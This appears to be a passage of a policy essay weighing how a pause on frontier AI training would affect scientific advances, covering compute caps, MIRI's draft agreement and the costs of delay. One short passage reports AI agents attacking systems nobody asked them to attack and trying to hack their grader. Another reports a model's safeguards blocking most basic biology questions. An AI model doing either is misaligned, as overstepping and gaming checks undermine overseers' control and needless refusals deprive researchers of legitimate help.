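A deeper objection is that a model learns different things from text than from measurements. A chemistry textbook can include an explanation of why salt water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water, but a network trained on a table of freezer readings has to find the pattern without one. When measurements are scarce, developers have to build in what they already know, as AlphaFold 2's developers did by designing the network to track every pair of amino acids. More data helps, but a network can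 predict familiar cases well by using shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar ones. AlphaFold-style systems therefore depend on the few people who understand both the science and machine learning.

The best evidence for the other side is that some general models can now read raw biological data. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein language models. They did much better on real sequences than on shuffled ones, so they must have used the order of the amino acids. Earlier Claude models showed less of this ability, and other companies' models showed little or none. But predicting the next amino acid falls far short of predicting a structure or designing a working protein.

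### Head-to-head tests in 2026

Two materials science studies each tested a model before and after specialised training, which makes it easier to tell what the training added. In *FrontierMat* (2026), specialised training raised the score of a small, downloadable Qwen model from 36.7% to 55.4%, level with GPT-6 Astra's 53.7% within the margin of error. The gain was smaller in *MatVerse* (2026), where the model's score on one test rose from 58.5% to 63.6%. That put it ahead of GPT-5.2 but well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 74.0%.

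Other comparisons point in different directions:

- **Interpreting experiments.** In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which asks models to interpret images and other evidence from experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised ones 25.0%. The models also differed in size and age, so specialisation may not explain the gap.
- **Predicting properties and designing molecules.** *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) reports that SciReasoner, a model trained for science, beat general language models on 75 of 86 tasks. When the comparison included specialist tools, it led on 67, so on about eight tasks a specialist tool beat both.
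- **Alloys.** *Materials Informatics* (2026) found almost identical errors for SteelBERT, a specialised model, and DeepSeek-R1, a general one, in predicting a property of aluminium alloys.
- **Choosing experiments.** In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4 chose too many amino acids of one type when it saw a particular protein's name, although they worked worse on average.

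Larger models did not always perform better either. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 language models on 26 tasks, and a general model with about 9 billion weights came first, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. NatureLM, a science-specific model, was below average.

Many of the "specialised" models in these tests are language models with extra scientific training. The results are therefore better evidence on whether to adapt a language model than on whether a language model could replace AlphaFold or GenCast.

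### What would continue without new frontier models?

Most narrow progress would probably continue during a pause on frontier training. New structure predictors, weather models and mammogram readers could use published methods, and they would benefit more from better measurements than from a stronger general model. Biologists could keep adapting ESM-2, and the *FrontierMat* result suggests that small general models with specialised training could keep improving too. That improvement might slow somewhat, because developers often train small models partly on the output of larger ones.

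Progress would slow more in combined systems, which rely on a general model's judgement. Models' ability to read raw protein sequences might also stall, since only very recent models do it well. Large broad scientific models could slow or stop if a compute limit covered them. The effect on chips is harder to predict, because a pause could reduce the demand that funds better chips but also free existing chips for science.

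Laboratories with plenty of data but nobody who can build a model might lose the most from a pause. Coding agents can already do some of that work, and better ones could let a small group of biologists or chemists train a specialised system without hiring a machine-learning team.

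## Which past advances would a frontier pause have stopped?

A pause on frontier training would have affected almost none of the narrow systems in the record, but it would very probably have stopped the models behind the famous proofs of 2026. Applying three possible pauses to each advance gives different results mainly for large biology models and the general models of 2025.

### Three designs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A six-month pause would have delayed later general models by about six months, so a lasting cap is a more informative test. The first design assumes that governments banned any training run larger than GPT-4's from March 2023 on. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table in the format of Epoch AI's database, gives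 GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

"More powerful" could also refer to ability, which would make the cap much stricter. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, outperforms GPT-4 but took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a seventh as much. An ability cap would have blocked it even though it falls under the compute cap. A compute cap is easier to apply because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

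The second design is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. The third, dated to early 2026, bans only general models stronger than the best of that time (such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and sets no limit on models trained on scientific data. All three let people keep using existing models.

### MIRI's limits and exemptions

MIRI proposes these rules:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
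| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years on the same chips. Clusters of more than 16 such chips would have to move to monitored sites.

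In the middle band, developers would hand over all their training code and data before starting a run. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. A hospital group training a large model that reads scans might find this hard to accept, although the draft includes protections for personal health information.

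MIRI deliberately set the ban's threshold below the frontier. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The low threshold leaves a margin for better training methods, which let later models do more with the same compute. The ban limits further training separately because many older models are free to download and could not be recalled, though inspectors could stop large upgrades to them.

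The agreement's technical agency could grant exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities that its director considers safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or receive presumed approval if it fell in the middle band. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

Another article of the draft encourages research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials and climate, as long as it does not advance general abilities. That article governs which research people may do but does not lift the compute limits, so a drug-discovery team with a very large model would still need an exemption.

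### AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2

AlphaFold 2's training compute follows from its hardware and training time. Jumper and colleagues trained it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which have two cores each, for about a week and then another four days. Each chip can do 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% of top speed, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the sum is

64 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

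This figure fits Epoch AI's broader finding that the largest protein language models take about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models, such as AlphaFold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts several leading biology language models of 2021 to 2023 at 10²² FLOP or more. Asimov Press's claim that Evo 2 took 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold would imply a higher figure for AlphaFold, about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, just above the threshold at which MIRI's rules require approval. The hardware details are better evidence than this claim, and both figures are far below the level MIRI would ban. AlphaFold 2's 64 chips are together about as fast as eight H100s, so a small laboratory could now repeat the training run.

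For Evo 2, the rule of thumb (6 × weights × training data) gives 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Compute-intensive models* lists the same figure. This is more than twice MIRI's limit, so the agreement would ban a run of this size unless the agency exempted it. Evo 2 is a research model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, and it is unclear whether the agency would exempt it as medical technology or another safe activity.

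Without an exemption, biologists would still have had Evo 2, but a weaker version. The developers could have stayed within the limit by training the same network on 4.1 trillion letters instead of 9.3 trillion. They also trained a version with 7 billion weights on 2.4 trillion letters. This smaller version took about 10²³ FLOP and would have needed only approval. ESM3, the large protein model, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developers would have had to cut training by only 7% to stay within the limit.

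### The record under each design

All the narrow and broad scientific advances in the table below came before MIRI's draft agreement, so it could not have stopped them. The MIRI column instead shows whether the agreement would stop a new training run of the same size. "Unknown" means the sources used here give no figure, not that the developer has kept it secret.

| Advance | Class | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Possible under a GPT-4 cap from March 2023? | Same run possible under MIRI's rules? | Possible under a halt on general models from early 2026? |
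|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin, antibiotic candidate | Narrow | 2020 | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2, protein structures | Narrow | 2021 | 3 × 10²¹ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transpara, breast screening | Narrow | Trial began 2021 | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Rentosertib, lung drug | Narrow | Target found 2019 | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| GNoME, crystals | Narrow | 2023 | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
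| GenCast, weather | Narrow | 2024 | Below 10²² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Narrow | 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| AlphaProof, Olympiad problems | Narrow | 2024 | Unknown | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| ESM3, protein design | Broad scientific | 2024 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Only with an exemption | Yes |
| Evo 2, DNA | Broad scientific | 2025 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Only with an exemption | Yes |
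| C2S-Scale, cancer drug lead | General | 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁴ for the Gemma model it started from | Yes | Probably, from the existing Gemma | Yes |
| AI Consult, Kenyan clinics | General | 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o | Unclear | No, but GPT-4o stays in use | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, AI co-scientist, Robin | Combined | 2025 | Unknown | Unclear | No, but their models stay in use | Yes |
| Jacobian counterexample | General | July 2026 | Unknown | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |
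| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | General | September 2026 | Unknown | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |
| Riemann hypothesis and other major proofs | General | October–November 2026 | Unknown | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |

A "no" in the table applies to the model, not to the theorem or drug it helped people find. They might have made the same discovery with an older model.

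Several of the entries for narrow systems are rough bounds on training compute. GenCast trained for five days on 32 Google chips, each slower than an H100. Even 32 H100s at half their top speed would have done only about 7 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The antibiotic network learned from 2,335 molecules, and Vara's mammogram reader from about 2 million images. Developers would have no reason to run 16 H100s for two years to train systems like these.

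AlphaProof is the narrow system for which this question is hardest to answer. It learned by attempting millions of problems, and MIRI's definition of a training run covers that kind of learning as well as learning from a fixed dataset. Practising on that scale can take a lot of compute, even for a narrow system. The models above 10²³ FLOP in Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* include AlphaGo, which can only play the board game Go, as well as Gemini.

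Even MIRI's rules would probably have allowed C2S-Scale, because it builds on Gemma, which Google had already trained. The rules limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 27 billion weights on about 600 billion more tokens, a large amount for a specialised dataset.

The same limit would probably have stopped the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. OpenAI began using the model only four days after starting to train it, so it was almost certainly an upgrade of an existing model. About 730 H100s running at 40% of top speed would reach 10²³ FLOP in four days, and OpenAI has far more than that.

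The GPT-4 cap is the only pause design that might have prevented the clinical and laboratory results of 2025. It might have stopped GPT-4o, which is estimated to have used nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4, though both estimates are uncertain enough that GPT-4o may have used less. Penda's clinics could perhaps have used GPT-4 instead, with somewhat worse advice. The loss for the research systems is harder to judge, because their tasks are much more demanding than commenting on a patient's notes.

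### Why biology mostly falls below the cap

Epoch AI reports that the largest training runs for biology models are about a hundredth of the size of frontier runs, though the gap can be larger depending on the models compared. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times as much as Evo 2. A cap aimed at models of Grok-3's size would therefore still allow much larger biology models, but the two largest well-known ones already exceed MIRI's much lower limit.

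A lasting cap at GPT-4's compute would not have held back biology in 2023, but it could be starting to do so now. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. If compute had kept growing at that pace after Evo 2, the largest of these models would have reached GPT-4's level by about the end of 2026.

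### Compute does not reveal what a model is for

Training Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the 2.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Gemma 3 27B, a general language model from Google. ESM3 took as much compute as Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for programming. In the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, a letter of DNA counts the same as a word of English.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also propose a pause based on compute, though they accept that compute is only an indirect measure of risk. They prefer it because inspectors can measure it before a model exists, while tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. That is a good reason to use compute to trigger scrutiny, but a weaker reason to treat a DNA model and a chatbot alike once inspectors have seen the training data.

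An agreement could instead set different limits for different kinds of data. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. The order was stricter on biology because of concerns about biological weapons, whereas MIRI's exemptions could be more lenient because MIRI worries mainly about AI systems that people cannot control.

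Rules based on data have loopholes too. Epoch AI points out that a developer could train a mostly text-based model on every known protein sequence and avoid the stricter limit, because biology would be a minority of the data. At ESM3's average of roughly 280 tokens per protein, the 7 billion or so known sequences come to about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 10 trillion typically used to train a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. If an agreement favoured biology, a developer could instead try to present a general model as a medical one. Inspectors with access to the training data would probably notice an obvious case, but they would have to use judgement with a language model that had extra biological training, like C2S-Scale.

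### Narrow models can also be dangerous

A model that can design a useful virus might help someone design a harmful one. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, restricting who can use the model or blocking harmful requests. But Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its 2026 biology database. The share falls to 1.4% without the frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards.

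Many of the other 98.6% of models do harmless tasks and need no safeguards, and some developers may have taken precautions without describing them, so the low share does not mean that these models are dangerous. In an earlier Epoch AI count, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards than the rest.

Some safeguards are also easy to undo. Evo 2's developers excluded certain viral sequences from its training data, but anyone can download the model and train it further on those sequences. Under MIRI's rules, this further training would need no approval if it used less than 10²² FLOP. A pause on general models would not address this risk, so an exemption for biology should depend on a model's potential for misuse as well as on how narrow it is.

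### Weaknesses of the exercise

Many of the compute figures are missing or rough. Only 163 of the 361 models in the biology dataset that Epoch AI analysed have compute estimates. Epoch AI thinks it has probably not overlooked any model far above the trend, since very large models attract attention, but it knows little about what drug companies train privately. Secrecy is worse for general models. Analysts estimated GPT-4o's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they knew, which can make a better-trained model look like a larger one.

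Better training methods also reduce the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate MIRI cites. At that pace, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by March 2026, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. Grok-3 took 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, a gap that better methods would close in about 2.8 years. The lasting GPT-4 cap might therefore have delayed a model like Grok-3 by about three years rather than prevented it.

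The delay could have been longer, because developers test many new methods in large experiments that a cap would restrict. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically, even though the compute behind the more demanding innovations has doubled each year. This is why MIRI would also restrict research on training methods. If those restrictions worked, the threefold yearly gain would shrink and MIRI's pause would delay advances longer than the GPT-4 cap would.

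Regulators could respond to better methods by lowering the limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. That would gradually bring scientific models under the ban, whether or not they had become more dangerous, and science would depend more on the exemptions as the pause went on. If regulators cut MIRI's limit threefold each year, it would fall below the 6 × 10²³ FLOP used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B, a large Chinese protein model, within six months, and below AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹ after a little over five years.

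The exercise is least reliable for estimating what people could have done with older models. When a computer can check the answers, a weaker model can sometimes succeed by making more attempts, but extra attempts don't help if the model can never find the key idea.

The work on the fluid equations is some evidence that older models could contribute. Buckmaster and Alpöge began working with Anthropic's models in about September 2025, before the second and third pauses would have started, but they proved their first major result only in August 2026, when much stronger models were available. Mathematicians with early-2026 models would plausibly have proved some of that year's theorems a little later, but this is much less plausible for mathematicians with only GPT-4.

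## How much would new frontier models add during the years of a pause?

A government considering a pause now needs to know what it would delay from here on, which depends on models that nobody has trained yet. The estimate can be split into three parts:

forgone benefit = yearly value of AI-driven advances × share that needs new frontier models × length of the delay

Suppose AI-driven advances in medicine would eventually save 1 million life-years a year, and a pause delays the ones that need new frontier models by three years. If those advances account for 20% of the benefit, people lose 600,000 life-years. If they account for 80%, people lose 2.4 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who agree about the value of AI and the length of the pause can still reach estimates of the loss that differ by a factor of four.

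In practice they would probably disagree by more, because someone who expects new models to account for most of the progress usually also expects that progress to be worth more. With a yearly value of 10 million life-years and a share of 80%, the loss is 24 million life-years, or 40 times the lowest figure.

The share also grows during a pause. It starts at zero, because the existing models are the best anyone would have had on the first day anyway. Suppose it then rises by 10 percentage points a year. It would average 10% over a two-year pause and 40% over an eight-year one. The two-year pause would delay a fifth of a year's worth of advances (2 × 10%), while the eight-year pause, which is four times as long, would delay 16 times as much, or 3.2 years' worth (8 × 40%).

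### Delays of months and delays of decades

Current proposals differ greatly in length. At the short end, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, though this is a median from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. At the long end, Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

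The table keeps the invented value of 1 million life-years a year and a fixed share.

| Length of delay | Loss if 20% needs new models | Loss if 80% needs new models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 83,000 life-years | 333,000 life-years |
| 3 years | 600,000 | 2.4 million |
| 13 years (2027 to 2040) | 2.6 million | 10.4 million |

The delay could be shorter or longer than the pause. Developers might catch up quickly afterwards, using chips and methods that had improved in the meantime, or they might take longer than expected if their training teams had found other jobs.

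### The limit set by slow steps

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and AI can remove at most three of them. However good the models become, the programme cannot take less than seven years. If AI does a fraction a of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

For the drug programme that is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. A pause could forgo only part of this gain, because existing systems already save some of the three years. If they save two, new frontier models could save at most one more.

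Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and calls the slow steps "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives Jones's example of software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. By the formula, free, unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Agrawal and colleagues cite a larger example from Jones, in which automating all cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%, the same figure the formula gives.

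Regulatory changes could shift this limit. Amodei accepts that regulation is a bottleneck and says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some trial patients. He also expects better drugs to need smaller trials, since a large effect can be detected in fewer patients. If such changes let AI remove five of the ten years instead of three, stronger models would add more and a pause would forgo more. But some of these reforms would also help drugs found with today's systems, so part of the gain would be available during a pause.

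### Saving time and improving the odds

The seven-year limit applies to speed, and AI can also help by raising the chance that a programme succeeds. Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of science as a product of four numbers, one for each stage of research from choosing a question to testing a design:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

In this formula, doubling any one of the four factors doubles the output of science. In Jones's account, doubling one achieves much less, because the others hold it back. His account seems right for a model that writes up results twice as fast, since the experiments would still take as long as before. The formula seems to fit better when a model picks better drug targets, because the same trials would then produce more new drugs even if none finished sooner.

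A frontier model that mainly produces more hypotheses would add little to laboratories whose backlog of untested ideas is already growing. Today's models are still weak at judging which ideas to test, so a model that did this better could add a great deal.

### What Jones's forecasts imply

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds these limits into a model of economic growth in which machines gradually take over both ordinary work and research. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

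On Agrawal and colleagues' slower path, output is 4% higher after 20 years than with constant growth, and 19% higher after 40. If that entire acceleration came three years late, rough interpolation suggests that output would be about 1% lower in year 20 and 3% lower in year 40. That is a lot of money, but far less than most people imagine when they say a pause would give up a golden age.

In the same paper, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. A frontier pause would be much milder, since companies could go on automating with existing models and narrow systems. But the calculation still raises a concern about long pauses, because it suggests that most of the long-run gain comes from machines taking on new tasks, and new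 frontier models are one of the main ways to make that possible.

The figures are preliminary and rest on shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he or she expects automation to come much sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to disagreement over how much weak links matter.

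Income is also a poor measure of medicine's benefits. As Conversable Economist remarks, the health gains from AI research could matter more to people than its effect on growth.

### The case that little would be lost

A pause could even speed up science for a while. AI companies now spend heavily on coding agents and automated AI research, which worry safety researchers most. If an agreement stopped only that work, the companies would have spare chips, data budgets and engineers, and an incentive to use them on biology or materials, where they could still sell products. Without an agreement, companies racing to have AI improve itself might outbid everyone else for chips and leave scientists with very few.

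Specialisation might also make up for a cap on training compute. One guess is that a model trained only on biology, with the full compute and data budget of a current frontier model, would be 10 to 100 times more capable at biology than a general model of the same size. Evidence for a gain that large is hard to find. In the head-to-head tests of 2026, specialised training improved small models' scores by far less than tenfold, and some science-specific language models did worse than general ones. Epoch AI's view that biology lacks good data more than it lacks compute also counts against the guess.

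A targeted pause would be hard to enforce, as people who favour it admit. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to keep checking which data and practice tasks go into each large training run. Developers could argue that practice in AI research also makes a model better at biology, and that practice might produce the kind of system the pause was meant to prevent. The benefit would also fade, because after some years scientists would be working with general models much weaker than the ones they would otherwise have had.

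Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case for powerful tools that stay under human control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that people can have most of what they want from AI without combining all three. AlphaFold, which is extremely good at one thing and does nothing unless someone runs it, is the kind of tool he describes, but the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are not.

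Demis Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, has expressed regret about the direction the industry took. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes him saying that, given the choice, he would have kept the technology in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He would have approached general AI the way physicists run CERN, the shared European laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer.

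The essay adds that AlphaFold 2 cost under $1 million to train, less than OpenAI spent running its models on an average day in 2024. That figure understates the cost of narrow science because it leaves out years of salaries and failed experiments. Chatbots also help pay for the laboratories that do this work and for the data centres. The essay's answer is that Google's search profits were funding DeepMind long before chatbots, and that the chatbot race drew attention away from science. Both points are fair, but they don't settle whether a pause would bring that attention back, since engineers who can no longer train frontier models might build better products with the old ones instead.

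Some opponents of slowing down want a similar change of direction. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) calls for AI companies to shift their focus from AI self-improvement to curing cancer.

### The case that much would be lost

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that most people underestimate how good the results of powerful AI could be. By "powerful AI" he means systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners, can use computers freely, and can run as millions of copies. His main forecast is that once such systems exist, biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

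Amodei's forecast amounts to about ten years of ordinary progress per year. If he is right, each year of delay leaves medicine about ten years behind where it would have been, for as long as the rapid period lasts. On this view, close to 100% of the gain requires new frontier models, because the whole forecast depends on systems more capable than any available when he made it.

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. Amodei thought powerful AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, according to Emma Pierson's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. That would prevent about 9.5 million deaths a year. If 80% of this gain needed new frontier models, each year of delay would mean about 7.6 million more deaths. If 20% did, it would mean 1.9 million.

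These figures assume that the cures would arrive, and they describe the yearly benefit once the treatments are in general use, which could be long after the models that found them. Most drugs that will reach patients in the next few years are already in trials, so a pause starting in 2027 would cause few deaths before the 2030s. Later deaths would matter just as much, but governments would have time to see whether the forecast was coming true and to end the pause if it was.

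### Deaths during a delay

Opponents of a slowdown sometimes speak of an "invisible graveyard", meaning the people who die because a cure came too late. Supporters of a pause have to accept that it would lead to such deaths if AI can do what its developers hope. They reply that the delay may also prevent deaths caused by AI.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, as generously as possible, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. If we count their lives equally, the delay would still be worth it for them if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only the 9.5 million cancer deaths, the threshold would be about 0.12 points.

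The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Yet under many assumptions his best strategy still includes a brief pause after developers reach the necessary capability and before they fully deploy it. They would then have the actual system to study, so each month of delay would improve safety more than it would have earlier.

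Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose interests count. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, the loss would fall on the eight billion people alive today, while intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. On that view, the risk to those people should be weighed against the deaths that would occur during a delay. People who think it matters whether humans exist in later centuries will put far more weight on avoiding extinction, and will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

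Delaying science also postpones dangers other than extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a hypothetical parent who can slow science by a year, delaying the date when small groups become able to make devastating biological weapons. In its example, everyone faces an extra 0.1% chance of death in each year after that date. Among 8 billion people, one year less of that risk would save about 8 million lives, close to the number at stake if the progress on cancer that Amodei forecasts came a year later.

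### Why the heads of AI companies asked for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei and several other chief executives called for AI development to slow down (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

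Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down anyway. First, AI has been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

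He also thinks developers could now use the time well. A pause made little sense in 2023, he argues, because the models were too weak to show what could go wrong with stronger ones, but an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, which is another reason someone hopeful about AI might want to go slowly. Curing a disease requires every step to succeed, from the target to the trial, while causing a disaster may require only one thing to break, such as the security of a bank or a virology laboratory. The first months of a delay could therefore avoid a good deal of danger while setting medicine back only a little.

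Amodei's proposal is much milder than a frontier pause. Training would continue, but developers would have time to make each model safe and outsiders would have time to check it. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland disagrees and wants an immediate pause on AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

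The voluntary steps so far would delay science very little. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. He also estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects that figure is slightly too low.

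*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) argued against the September calls in TIME two weeks later, and TechRadar reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Some suspicion is reasonable, because each company would keep its competitive position in a slowdown that binds them all. But developers also have a strong commercial interest in promising that cures will come soon, so their willingness to postpone those cures is somewhat better evidence than their forecasts.

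### A patient who would rather wait

Pierson hopes that more powerful AI will be delayed, although she has more to gain from fast progress than most people. She is 35, carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer, and recently had her ovaries removed.

One reason is that she doubts it will cure cancer soon, because the data come from slow experiments and from patients, on whom nobody can experiment freely. She also thinks researchers aren't yet making full use of the AI they already have. Her students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code, and one recently told her excitedly about a medical discovery made with AI's help.

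Pierson's other reason is that society cannot keep up. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards against biological weapons initially blocked most basic questions about biology. She writes that this made it far less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for a time. Biologists gain nothing from a frontier model they cannot use, so better safeguards could make the models more useful to science as well as less dangerous.

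### Can past systems predict stronger ones?

Mathematics gives the strongest reason not to rely on past results when estimating the share. An estimate made that way in January 2026 would have been near zero, and the proofs that followed would have shown within a year that it was badly wrong.

The record is a better guide to slow steps such as growing cells and running trials, because they do not depend on the model. It is also a fair guide to weather forecasting and breast screening, which rely on small specialised systems that a pause would not cover.

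General models' share of scientific results has recently grown more than their share of benefits to people, because the major proofs have so far had few practical uses. How much new frontier models would add depends mostly on biology and drugs, as an invented example shows. Suppose mathematics and computing provide 5% of the value of AI-driven advances over the next decade, and 90% of that value depends on new frontier models. Weather and imaging provide 35%, of which 5% depends on them. Biology and drugs provide the remaining 60%. If a fifth of the value in biology and drugs depends on new models, the overall share is 18%. If four-fifths does, the overall share is 54%. Raising the figure for mathematics and computing from 90% to 100% would add only half a percentage point to either total.

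Researchers could measure the uncertain part. A laboratory could collect hypotheses about the same disease from a two-year-old model, a new model and a panel of experts, then test them all without knowing which source each came from. If the new model's ideas worked twice as often as the old one's, a pause would forgo a great deal of medical progress. If they worked about equally often, the laboratory could do nearly as well with the old model.
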